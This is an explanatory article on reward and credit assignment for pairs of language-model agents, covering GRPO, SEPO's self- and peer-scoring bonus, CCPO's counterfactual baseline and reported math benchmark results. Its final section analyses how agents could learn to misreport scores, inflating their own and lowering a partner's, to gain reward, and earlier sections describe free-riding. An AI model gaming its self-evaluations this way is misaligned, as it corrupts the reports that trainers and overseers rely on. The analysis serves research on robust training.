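# Self- and peer-evaluation as a training signal for language-model agents, and how an external verifier is kept decisive

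## How a team's outcome becomes a learning signal

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task with a definite result, such as solving a mathematics problem, fixing a broken program or placing an order in an online shop. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from an external verifier, which is a check the agents do not control, such as an answer key or a test suite. Agents can also rate their own output (self-evaluation) or each other's (peer evaluation), and training can use these ratings alongside the verifier's score or in place of it.

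Ratings of this kind are detailed and easy to collect, but they can be wrong. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization (SEPO), which aims to use them while keeping the verifier's score decisive. SEPO is designed for pairs of agents that solve problems together. It starts from the verifier's score and adjusts it by a small, bounded amount based on the agents' ratings. The adjustment is meant to address the limits of using the verifier's score alone.

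### Learning from verified outcomes

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes several complete solutions, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Each solution is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. The verifier compares each final answer with the key and returns the verified outcome, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm converts these outcomes into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. It then changes the model's parameters to make the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. The process repeats with the updated model on the next problem, many thousands of times.

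The most common rule for the conversion is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the advantage of rollout i as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the reward of that rollout, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training therefore makes the success more likely and the failures less likely, and it weights the success three times as heavily as each failure. With two successes out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Marking failures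 as −1 instead of 0 would leave the advantages unchanged, because it doubles both the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean.

GRPO needs less compute than older algorithms because it compares each rollout's reward with the group mean instead of training a second network to predict how well the model should expect to do. But a problem produces an update only when its rollouts receive different rewards. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem has a direction (away from the wrong rollouts, toward the right ones) and a multiplier equal to σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If k of G rollouts are right, σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. For four rollouts, σ is 0.43 with one success, 0.5 with two, and zero with none or all four.

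GRPO gives each rollout a single advantage and applies it to every token. If a ten-line solution goes wrong only in its last line, the nine correct lines get the same negative advantage as the wrong one. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this happens, using a GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Another language model split the answers into steps and judged each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In the failed answers, 51.5% of the steps were locally correct, and GRPO penalised all of them. In the successful answers, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO rewarded those. The labels come from a language model rather than a proof checker, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but roughly half the steps in failed answers is still a large share to penalise wrongly.

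Deciding how much each step, or each agent, contributed to an outcome is the problem of credit assignment. It gets harder with a team.

### Two agents, one reward

Li and colleagues study one of the simplest possible teams, made up of two agents. The Thinker reads the problem and writes out reasoning. The Solver reads the problem and the Thinker's text, then gives the final answer. The verifier receives only that answer. The obvious way to train the pair is to give both agents the same reward, +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

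Now let the pair try one problem four times: how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7? (There are 142 multiples of 7 up to 999 and 14 of them are below 100, so the answer is 128.)

| Rollout | Thinker | Solver | Verified outcome | Advantage of both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the question | Works it out alone: 128 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Says to subtract 14 from 142 | Subtracts wrongly: 138 | −1 | −1 |
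| 3 | Says to subtract 14 from 142 | Subtracts correctly: 128 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | Says to divide 900 by 7 and round up | Copies the result: 129 | −1 | −1 |

In the first rollout, the Thinker contributes nothing and still gets the full reward. This is free-riding, in which an agent collects the team's reward without helping to earn it. In the second, the Thinker supplies a correct plan, but training pushes it away from that plan because the Solver gets the subtraction wrong. The Thinker sends the same message in the third rollout and is rewarded for it.

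The errors from the misplaced rewards in the table partly average out. If good plans help, they will precede right answers more often than empty messages do, and over enough rollouts the Thinker's average update will point the right way. A theorem in Li and colleagues' paper implies the same. Their other method, Counterfactual Credit for Policy Optimization (CCPO), has the Solver also answer without the Thinker, and credits the Thinker only with the difference. They show that subtracting the solo result leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as that result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can reduce noise, but only when the solo result is a good enough baseline. The misplaced rewards are therefore mostly a problem of noise, though a serious one when training uses four rollouts per problem, as theirs did.

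Averaging does not fix the other half of free-riding. When the Solver would succeed with or without help, an empty message gets the same reward as a careful one, so the shared reward gives the Thinker no incentive to write carefully. Such problems may be common. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from trained pairs at test time, accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for the smallest model they tried, and from 53.4% to 52.0% and from 77.6% to 76.0% for two others. The Thinker therefore helps a little, but the Solver probably did not need it on most of the problems that the pair gets right, and the shared reward credits the Thinker for those too.

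There is also direct evidence that trained agents free-ride. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns and both learn from the final outcome. The study measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. Afterwards the reasoning agent had much less, and it often just summarised or copied what the planner had written. The free-rider here was the second agent, the reverse of the example above. Accuracy on MATH500 went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, but that is a difference of three problems and shows little by itself, so the influence measurement is the better evidence.

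Zhang and colleagues trace part of the laziness to ReMA's training formula rather than to the shared reward. The formula divides each rollout's update by its number of turns. Of two equally successful conversations, the shorter one therefore tends to get a larger update per turn, and conversations in which one agent does nothing tend to be short. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

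Few papers on credit assignment for language models deal with teams of agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and counts 56 of them as core methods. Of these, 21 deal with a single chain of reasoning, 31 with agents that act over many turns or with a mixture of the two, and four with multiple agents. The count depends on judgement calls, and Zhang does not claim to have made a systematic review. CCPO, for instance, is listed among the agentic methods, although Li and colleagues train two agents with it. Reclassifying a paper or two would still leave multi-agent methods a small minority. The four multi-agent methods also assign credit quite differently. M-GRPO compares outcomes across different team compositions, SHARP estimates each agent's marginal contribution by sampling coalitions, and Dr. MAS normalises each agent's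 advantages separately. Only MAPPA, the fourth, bases credit on a model's ratings of individual actions.

### Groups in which every rollout ends the same way

The second gap follows from the formula. If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The verified outcome then gives neither agent in the team a learning signal, however much the rollouts differ in quality along the way.

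How often all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail depends on the difficulty of the problem. If the model solves it with probability p, the chance that G independent rollouts all agree is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that chance is less than 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Real training sets contain many easy and many hard problems. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of over 215,000 problems with known solve rates.

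The problem looks worse in logs from actual training runs. Yu and colleagues recorded same-outcome groups in 58.77% of the steps of a GRPO run on MATH with eight rollouts per problem, and the share grew from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report preliminary runs on ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. They also used eight rollouts per task, and 59 to 64% of their training groups were same-outcome groups. With groups of this size, the outcome can therefore provide no learning signal in well over half of the training groups. Their proposed method, FAULT, uses an agent's diagnosis of its own errors to recover a signal from such groups.

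Some of that is no loss, because a model that gets a short sum right eight times out of eight may have little left to learn from it. It may still have something to learn from a household task it always completes, since one successful rollout may go straight to the right cupboard while another opens every drawer first. The groups in which every rollout fails fall on the hardest tasks, where a signal would be most useful.

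More sampling helps up to a point. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout has the same outcome and samples new ones. Larger groups are also more likely to have mixed outcomes, but the group size needed rises steeply for hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that if the model solves a problem half the time, it needs 11 rollouts before the average update reaches 95% of the strength it would have in a very large group. If the model solves the problem 5% of the time, it needs 69. For an agent that takes thirty steps per attempt, 69 attempts at one task require a lot of computing. Even then, the verifier gives only one score per rollout, which doesn't show which step or agent was responsible for the outcome.

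### What the agents' own ratings could add

The agents' ratings could, in principle, fill both gaps. In the first rollout in the table, a Solver reviewing its work might report that the Thinker's message was no use. In the second, it might notice that the plan was fine but the subtraction was wrong. A shared −1 or +1 doesn't contain this information. Ratings can also differ between rollouts that all succeeded or all failed, so the algorithm has something to compare even when the verified outcomes are identical.

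The ratings also take little extra computation. SEPO asks each agent to rate itself and its partner on a short fixed scale after a rollout that training already requires. To get information about the Thinker, CCPO has the Solver answer every problem again without help, as many times as the pair answered it together, and the verifier must score those answers too.

But a language model generates the rating, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it is correct. In the fourth rollout, the Solver copied 129 from a faulty rule, presumably because it did not see the fault. If asked to rate the Thinker's message, it may well give a high mark for the same reason. Models sometimes notice on review what they missed at first, so such ratings can still have some value, but they are least reliable when the model does not understand the problem, which is when correction matters most.

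Asking a second agent to evaluate the work helps less if that agent is the same model under another instruction, because it has the same blind spots. This is the case in ReMA, where both agents share one set of parameters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that when the scoring model comes from the same family as the model doing the work, the two drift together during training and the score stops being informative.

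Zhang's survey lists self-evaluation bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own steps, as the main risk of letting a model act as its own critic. More generally, Zhang treats a model's judgement of a step as a proxy for that step's contribution until someone has calibrated it, for example by returning to the same state, changing the step and checking whether the result changes. Once a rating affects the reward, training changes how the agent rates as well as how it works, so the agent can learn to raise its reward by rating differently.

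Li and colleagues acknowledge that self- and peer-scoring "can be noisy or exploitable", and they claim no theoretical guarantee for SEPO. Zhu and colleagues, whose method relies much more on self-diagnosis, still call the terminal reward "the only judgement guaranteed correct". "Guaranteed" is a strong word, since an answer key can contain mistakes, but an agent cannot change the key by learning to describe its work more favourably.

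## Turning self- and peer-scores into rewards for each agent

SEPO gives the Thinker and the Solver slightly different rewards instead of one shared reward. The difference comes entirely from the agents' scores for themselves and each other. The calculation is short, and working through it by hand shows some consequences that are easy to miss in the formula.

### From scores to rewards

SEPO starts from the verified outcome, R, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Li and colleagues limit the agents' scores to a fixed, ordered set of levels, so an agent cannot award itself an arbitrarily high score.

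SEPO then combines the two scores that each agent has received. For the Thinker, the fused score is

s_T = η × (Thinker's score for itself) + (1 − η) × (Solver's score for the Thinker)

where η, the fusion weight, sets how much self-evaluation counts relative to peer evaluation. The Solver's fused score, s_S, has the same form. Dividing each fused score by the sum of the two gives the role weights:

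w_T = s_T / (s_T + s_S) and w_S = s_S / (s_T + s_S)

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero when both scores are zero. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so one agent's share can rise only if the other's falls.

An optional step, group centring, subtracts the agent's average weight over all rollouts of the same problem. A Solver that takes two thirds of the credit in every rollout then gets no bonus for it, and only a departure from its usual share counts. The result is the agent's bonus, and its reward is

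r = 1 + 0.2 × bonus, if the answer is right

r = −1 − 0.2 × bonus, if the answer is wrong

Li and colleagues have separate coefficients for credit after a success and blame after a failure, but both are 0.2 by default.

Suppose that in one rollout the Thinker scores its own message 0.75, the Solver scores that message 0.25, and both agents score the Solver 1.0. Assume that the fusion weight and each agent's average weight in the group are all 0.5.

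| | Thinker | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Score from itself | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Score from its partner | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fused score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Role weight | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bonus after centring | −0.167 | +0.167 |
| Reward if the answer is right | 0.967 | 1.033 |
| Reward if the answer is wrong | −0.967 | −1.033 |

With equal coefficients, the two formulas for r reduce to r = R × (1 + 0.2 × bonus), so SEPO multiplies the verified outcome by a factor close to 1. If the rubric has no negative levels, the weights lie between 0 and 1, and with four rollouts per problem the factor stays between 0.85 and 1.15. A wrong answer therefore never gets a higher reward than a right one. The two bonuses also cancel, so the pair's total reward stays at +2 or −2. This keeps the verifier dominant, at least until GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small differences.

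Group centring has little effect. Without it, the weight itself would presumably serve as the bonus, and the typical gap between a success and a failure would be about 2.2 instead of 2. When all outcomes in a group are the same, centring changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway.

Turning the scores into shares also discards their absolute level. Suppose two rollouts both succeed, but the agents rate themselves and each other 1.0 throughout one and 0.25 throughout the other because they think they worked poorly. Each agent's weight is one half in both rollouts, so SEPO treats the rollouts identically. Ratings could in principle separate a clean success from a lucky one, but SEPO uses them only to decide which agent did more.

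### What a high score means after a failure

The last row of the table may look odd. Both agents gave the Solver full marks, and it received the larger penalty.

In the rollout from the earlier example, the Thinker correctly says to subtract 14 from 142, and the Solver gets 138. If both agents notice the error and give the Thinker 1.0 and the Solver 0.25, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With group means of 0.5 again, the Thinker's reward is −1.06 and the Solver's is −0.94. SEPO therefore uses accurate ratings to penalise the Thinker more than the Solver, which made the error.

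The formula makes sense if a high score means that the agent strongly influenced the result, for better or worse, but not if it means that the agent did good work. The two readings mostly agree after a success, which may be why the difference is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues describe the adjustment after a wrong answer as redistributing responsibility, which fits the influence reading. But a language model asked to score a contribution may well score its quality, so the wording of the rubric matters a great deal.

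Neither Li and colleagues' paper nor their project page gives the rubric's levels or the fusion weight. The paper's settings include η = 1.0, but that η is a CCPO parameter, not SEPO's fusion weight, which uses the same letter. If it were the fusion weight, SEPO would ignore peer scores.

They also do not specify whether training applies to the tokens in which an agent writes its scores. If it does, each score helps set the reward that then makes similar scores more or less likely. If training skips those tokens, it does not directly reinforce or discourage scoring habits, but they can still shift because the same parameters produce both the scores and the mathematics. This choice considerably affects how easily agents learn to manipulate their scores.

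### Removing the Thinker

CCPO, the other method in the same paper, tests the Thinker's contribution directly. For each problem, it compares the pair's four joint rollouts with four answers that the Solver gives alone. The Thinker's raw credit for a rollout is

Δ = R_joint − R_solo

If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the Thinker gets +1 when the pair succeeds but the Solver alone fails, −1 when the pair fails but the Solver alone succeeds, and 0 when the results match. A Thinker that merely restates the question to a capable Solver usually gets 0.

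The Solver's contribution can't be measured by removing it, because there would be no answer left to check. Its reward instead combines its standardised results with and without the Thinker. The joint result gets more weight when the Thinker has been helping in recent training, and the solo result gets more weight otherwise.

CCPO first rescales Δ by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. It then passes the result through a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that keeps every value between −1 and +1, and compares the rollouts within a group, as GRPO does. These steps limit the effect of extreme values, but they also make the method depart somewhat from the theory behind it.

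### Why the solo result is a safe baseline

A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward. A small example shows why using the Solver's solo result as a baseline doesn't change the expected update.

Suppose the Thinker can write only two messages, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Training adjusts p. The standard policy-gradient rule multiplies each reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the message that the Thinker wrote, which is 1/p for A and −1/(1 − p) for B. If the two messages earn R_A and R_B on average, the average update is

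p × (1/p) × R_A − (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p)) × R_B = R_A − R_B

The probabilities cancel, leaving an average update of R_A − R_B, so p rises exactly when A's reward is higher than B's. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward doesn't change the average update, because (R_A − b) − (R_B − b) = R_A − R_B.

The cancellation requires b to have the same average whichever message the Thinker wrote. The Solver's solo result satisfies this because the Solver never saw the message. The same argument holds with thousands of possible messages. Their probabilities always sum to 1, so the derivatives of their log-probabilities average to zero, and multiplying those derivatives by something unrelated to the message keeps their average at zero.

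A self-score does not meet the condition. If the Thinker gives itself 0.9 on average after message A and 0.5 after message B, adding the score to the reward, multiplied by a coefficient c, adds 0.4c to the update in favour of A, regardless of how often each message leads to a right answer. The Solver's score for the Thinker fails in the same way, because the Solver reads the message before scoring it.

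In SEPO the distortion is usually small. Suppose the pair solves a problem 80% of the time after A and 81% of the time after B, and the Thinker's share averages 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B whether or not the answer is right. The verified outcome averages 0.60 for A and 0.62 for B, so a shared reward favours B. With a group mean share of 0.5, SEPO's reward averages 0.60 × 1.02 = 0.612 for A and 0.62 × 0.98 = 0.608 for B, so it favours A. B would need a success rate about 1.2 percentage points higher than A's to offset the difference in shares. This calculation leaves out GRPO's standardisation, which changes the result when outcomes are all alike.

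If the Thinker rates A higher because A really is more useful, the self-score may still speed up learning. But a self-score helps only if it is accurate, whereas the solo baseline is safe even when it is a poor estimate.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves the baseline result for a much wider class of systems, including pipelines like the Thinker and Solver. It also classifies various training signals by whether they keep the expected update correct. The signal most similar to a self-score uses a learned model to predict the reward twice, once from outputs that include the agent's own and once without it, and credits the agent with the difference. The paper marks this signal "not guaranteed". It proves that another signal that depends on the agent's own output does keep the expected update correct, but the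 proof requires the exact probability that the system selects each agent's answer. Nothing comparable is known about how a language model chooses its self-score.

### What the guarantee costs CCPO

If subtracting the solo result is guaranteed to leave the expected update unchanged, the subtraction cannot create an incentive that the shared reward lacked.

When the Solver needs no help, a careful message and an empty one still receive the same reward, because the same solo result is subtracted from both on average. Li and colleagues write that counterfactual credit "explicitly discourages free-riding", but the subtraction can do so only by making the existing signal less noisy. Any further effect must come from the Solver's separate reward or from the later processing, which applies a hyperbolic tangent that the proof about the subtraction does not cover.

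Whether the subtraction reduces noise depends on the Solver. Suppose the Thinker's message makes no difference and the Solver is right 90% of the time. The average squared reward, which roughly governs the noise in the update, falls from 0.9 to 0.18 after subtraction. If the Solver is right only 10% of the time, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Li and colleagues state that, in general, the solo result must be closer to the best possible baseline than zero is for the subtraction to reduce noise.

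GRPO compares each reward with the group mean, not with zero. Suppose all four joint rollouts succeed and the Solver alone gets right, wrong, right and wrong. Subtracting each solo score from its paired joint score gives 0, 1, 0 and 1. After centring, training encourages the Thinker's second and fourth messages and discourages the first and third, although the solo attempts didn't depend on any of them. Pairing the solo and joint attempts differently would have rewarded different messages.

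If the Solver does equally well alone, subtracting a randomly paired solo result doubles the variance of the Thinker's reward within a group. Averaging the four solo results before subtracting them would remove the random pairing. But subtracting the group mean would then cancel the baseline almost entirely, leaving roughly the shared reward. So CCPO may well help, but its theorem doesn't explain why it would help under GRPO.

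### Larger teams

Ben-Gal and Tong offer better evidence that removing an agent can provide a useful signal, though they study a different kind of team. In their experiments, several agents answer the same question, a router picks one answer, and the verifier grades only that one. An agent's removal contribution is the reward the system earned minus the reward it would have earned if the router had picked from only the other agents' answers. When agents share a reward, chance variation in the other agents' answers adds noise to each agent's update, so removing that noise should matter more as the team grows.

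The noise in such a signal has three parts: a floor that no baseline can remove, a part that grows with the distance between the chosen baseline and the best one, and the error in estimating the contribution. This estimation error can outweigh the benefit of using a less noisy signal. With Llama-3.2-3B agents on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the exact removal contribution had about a quarter of the shared reward's noise early in training and about half later. The estimate computable from ordinary training data had 1.9 times the shared reward's noise early and 15.4 times later, because it divides by the router's probability of picking each agent, which becomes tiny once the router grows confident.

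In the main training test, the router picked uniformly at random, which kept the division under control. The predictions were fixed before any of the nine-agent teams ran. Across the test's three learning rates, the agent trained on the removal signal beat its counterpart trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵). At the highest of those rates, four of the ten agents trained on shared reward collapsed, meaning they ended more than five percentage points below their untrained accuracy. None of the ten trained on the removal signal did.

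With three agents, none of the signals outperformed the others. That is the more relevant result for a team of two, although a router choosing among complete answers is quite unlike a Thinker feeding a Solver. Ben-Gal and Tong also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When they applied it to a less noisy version of their signal, the noise rose from 0.73 to 1.92 times that of shared reward. Their training results therefore support removal credit with large teams and a plain policy gradient, but provide little evidence about CCPO as Li and colleagues ran it.

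They also prove that rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picks gives a biased update, because an agent can raise its own reward by displacing a competitor whose answer was just as good. SEPO rewards both agents, so the bias is far smaller, but one agent can still increase its share of the bonus at the other's expense.

### Dividing the outcome fairly

Removal credit is also limited because the amount an agent adds depends on which other agents are present. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents interact, no single number per agent can account for what every possible sub-team achieves.

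An agent's contribution can depend on which other agents are present. In Li and colleagues' removal test, the smallest model's Thinker and Solver scored 61.0% together, and the Solver scored 56.4% alone. Adding the Thinker to the Solver therefore raised the score by 4.6 points, although the Thinker alone scores 0 because it gives no answer.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what an agent adds to the team's score over every order in which the team could assemble. With two agents there are two orders, so the Thinker's value is the average of 0 and 4.6, or 2.3 points, and the Solver's is the average of 56.4 and 61.0, or 58.7. The two values sum to the team's score of 61.0. The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the team's score, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing,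 and when two tasks are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares from the separate tasks.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language-model teams on Shapley values in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* To find out what a sub-team would have achieved, they replay the recorded conversation up to the first turn of an agent outside it. The sub-team then writes new messages from that point, while the excluded agents contribute nothing or a fixed stand-in replaces them. The evaluator scores each result, and an agent that makes the team worse can receive negative credit.

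A language-model judge then labels each message by whether it advanced the agent's overall contribution, worked against it or did neither. The judge can divide the agent's credit among its messages but can't change the total. SEPO uses ratings in a similar way, but it also uses them to split credit between agents, whereas Yang and colleagues determine that split by rerunning the team.

For failed attempts, they drop Shapley values and instead locate the first error, then build preferences that penalise harmful steps and favour attempts at repair. A later agent that tries to fix a mistake therefore does not share the blame for it. SEPO has no equivalent procedure for failed attempts.

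The obvious obstacle is the amount of computation, since a team of three has eight possible sub-teams, counting the empty one, and a team of nine has 512. Yang and colleagues' proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it is unknown whether the extra precision would justify the computation. A fair division of credit also isn't automatically a valid training signal. According to Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis, contributions measured by deleting several agents at once may not preserve the expected update. A narrower 2026 method, C3 (*Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment*), freezes the context from the transcript and estimates credit locally.

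### How SEPO performed

Li and colleagues tested SEPO with GSPO, a method related to GRPO that limits how much each update can change the probability of a whole answer rather than of each token. They trained pairs of agents built from two base models and tested them on five sets of math problems. The scores below are percentages correct, and the last column gives the gap between SEPO and shared reward as a number of problems.

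| Base model | Test set | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO | SEPO against shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 57.80 | 59.20 | 59.20 | +7 problems |
| | AIME25 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| | AMC23 | 42.50 | 42.50 | 35.00 | −3 |
| | Gaokao2023 | 46.23 | 47.01 | 46.49 | +1 |
| | MinervaMath | 16.18 | 15.44 | 16.91 | +2 |
| OLMo3-7B | MATH500 | 87.00 | 84.40 | 87.00 | 0 |
| | AIME25 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 0 |
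| | AMC23 | 82.50 | 80.00 | 85.00 | +1 |
| | Gaokao2023 | 73.25 | 73.77 | 73.25 | 0 |
| | MinervaMath | 27.91 | 30.15 | 26.47 | −4 |

Some of the percentage differences amount to only a few problems. AMC23 has 40 problems, so SEPO's lead of 2.5 points with OLMo3 is one problem, and its deficit of 7.5 points with Qwen2.5 is three. Out of roughly 2,450 problems across all ten rows, SEPO solves four more than shared reward, and CCPO solves two more. Training itself makes a much larger difference. Pairs trained with shared reward solve about 80 more problems than untrained pairs, excluding one row with no untrained score.

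Five more comparisons used a Thinker and Solver with different base models. SEPO did best on MATH500 and AMC23, and CCPO did best on AIME25 and MinervaMath. SEPO did no better against shared reward in this setting, with two wins, two ties and one loss, although a partner with different blind spots ought to give more useful peer scores.

Across the 15 comparisons, SEPO wins six, ties six and loses three. If each method were equally likely to win, SEPO would win at least six of the nine untied comparisons about a quarter of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because the 15 comparisons rest on only three trained SEPO pairs, each tested five times. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once, so how much the scores vary with the random seed is unknown. For an accuracy near 58% on 500 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 2.2 points, which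 is larger than SEPO's largest gain on MATH500. Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences, but they also describe the gains over shared reward under GSPO as "consistent across most mathematical reasoning scenarios", which six wins in 15 do not support.

The evidence for CCPO is somewhat stronger in separate runs with GRPO, where it solved 5 to 11 more MATH500 problems than shared reward with each of the four base models. But these were also single runs, and CCPO used extra compute for the solo answers. With OLMo3 under GSPO, it solved 13 fewer MATH500 problems than shared reward. If the GRPO gains are real, the Solver's blended reward is a plausible source, since the subtraction should do little by itself.

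Li and colleagues report no test that isolates the effect of SEPO's scores. The simplest test would replace the agents' ratings with random numbers drawn from the same levels. Random bonuses could change the results without carrying any information about who helped, because they would also produce updates in same-outcome groups, where shared reward produces none. The same experiments could also test the quality of the ratings by checking whether the Thinker's share tends to be larger on problems where the pair outperforms the Solver alone.

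## What an agent gains by misreporting

Each agent in SEPO writes two of the four scores that set its reward. Li and colleagues do not calculate how much an agent could gain by misreporting these scores, but this follows from their formula, which gives a reward of 1 + 0.2 × bonus for a right answer and −1 − 0.2 × bonus for a wrong one.

Suppose an agent misreports in a way that raises its weight, and therefore its bonus, by d. Its reward rises by 0.2d if the pair succeeds and falls by 0.2d if the pair fails, because a larger weight also brings a larger share of the blame. If the agent writes its scores before it learns the outcome, and the pair succeeds with probability p, the expected change is

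0.2 × d × p − 0.2 × d × (1 − p) = 0.2 × d × (2p − 1)

So an agent gains by overstating its role only when p is above one half. If the pair solves a problem 90% of the time, an agent that raises its weight by 0.2 gains 0.032 on average. If the pair solves it only 10% of the time, the agent loses 0.032 on average and would do better to understate its role.

An agent that already knows the outcome can gain 0.2d every time by claiming credit after a success and disclaiming it after a failure. Li and colleagues do not say whether their agents know the outcome when they write the scores. Even if the agents don't know, the Solver has just produced the answer and may have a fair idea of whether it is right.

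The expected gain is linear in p, so for an agent that inflates on every problem, only the average success rate matters. Before training, the OLMo3 pair solved 82.6% of MATH500 and the Qwen2.5-1.5B pair solved 54.0%. At those rates, inflating every weight by 0.2 would gain an agent about 0.026 per problem in the OLMo3 pair and 0.003 in the Qwen2.5 pair. Better teams therefore have a stronger incentive to inflate. An agent that can tell easy problems from hard ones gains even more by inflating only when it expects success, but then its scores reflect its confidence in the answer rather than who did the work.

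### When both agents misreport

If the fusion weight is 0.5 and every honest score is 0.75, both agents have a weight of 0.5. If one agent instead reports 1 for itself and 0 for its partner, its fused score rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and its partner's falls to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. The misreporting agent's weight is then 0.875 / 1.25, or 0.7. The table gives the agent's weight for each combination of reports.

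| | Partner scores honestly | Partner inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scores honestly | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agent inflates | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Inflating adds 0.2 to an agent's weight whatever its partner does, so both agents have a reason to inflate on problems that the pair usually solves. If both do, their weights are 0.5 in every rollout no matter who did the work. The scores then carry no information, and the pair is back to a shared reward. Neither agent loses anything compared with mutual honesty, since the weights add up to one either way.

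Most of the gain comes from lowering the partner's score. An agent that raises its own score to 1 and leaves its partner's at 0.75 gets a weight of 0.54. If it keeps its own score at 0.75 and gives its partner 0, it gets a weight of 0.67.

Dropping the self-scores would therefore be worse than doing nothing. With peer scores alone, the Thinker's weight is the Solver's score for the Thinker divided by the sum of the two peer scores, so a Thinker that gives the Solver 0 takes the entire weight. With self-scores alone, the most it could get against an honest partner is 1 / 1.75, or 0.57. Peer evaluation is easier to exploit here than self-evaluation because the two weights must sum to one and an agent can lower its partner's score to zero. These figures assume that the rubric has a zero level. If its lowest level were 0.25, the Thinker could reach only 0.75 with peer scores alone, which is still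 more than it could get by inflating its self-score.

### What training reinforces

An agent can learn to misreport without understanding the reward formula or intending anything. The model samples its scores, so they vary between rollouts. If training covers the tokens that express the scores, it makes the scores from better-rewarded rollouts more likely.

Suppose that four rollouts all succeed and the Thinker happens to score itself generously in one of them, which gives it a weight of 0.7 there and 0.5 in the others. After group centring, its reward is 1.03 in the generous rollout and 0.99 in the others. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as one right answer and three wrong ones would produce. If all four rollouts had failed, the generous one would have received an advantage of −1.73. On a problem that the pair solves 80%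 of the time, all four rollouts succeed in 41% of groups and all four fail in 0.2%, so training reinforces the generous score far more often than it discourages it.

The verifier does not correct inflated scores. If the agents write their scores after the Solver has answered, the scores can't change whether the answer is right. The verified outcome therefore has zero average effect on the score tokens, by the same cancellation that makes the Solver's solo result a safe baseline. That leaves the bonus as the only systematic pressure on how agents score, even when the verifier supplies most of the total reward. A smaller bonus coefficient would slow the drift toward inflated scores in groups with mixed outcomes, but would not reverse it.

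Once an agent inflates the scores it gives in every rollout, it gains nothing by doing so, because the group comparison cancels the inflation. But if it then scores honestly in one rollout of a problem that the pair usually solves, that rollout gets a below-average reward, so training pushes the agent back toward inflation.

If training skips the score tokens, this direct pressure disappears and the incentive shifts to the messages. The bonus now reinforces whatever text earns the Thinker a larger share, which could be better reasoning or just a confident tone and a claim to have checked every step. A warning that one step may be wrong could lower the Thinker's share even though it helps the Solver catch an error. The verifier's reward counteracts this because the message affects the answer, and even a small rise in the success rate can make up for the lost share. Leaving the score tokens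 untrained is therefore safer, although training can still favor more persuasive messages over slightly more honest ones.

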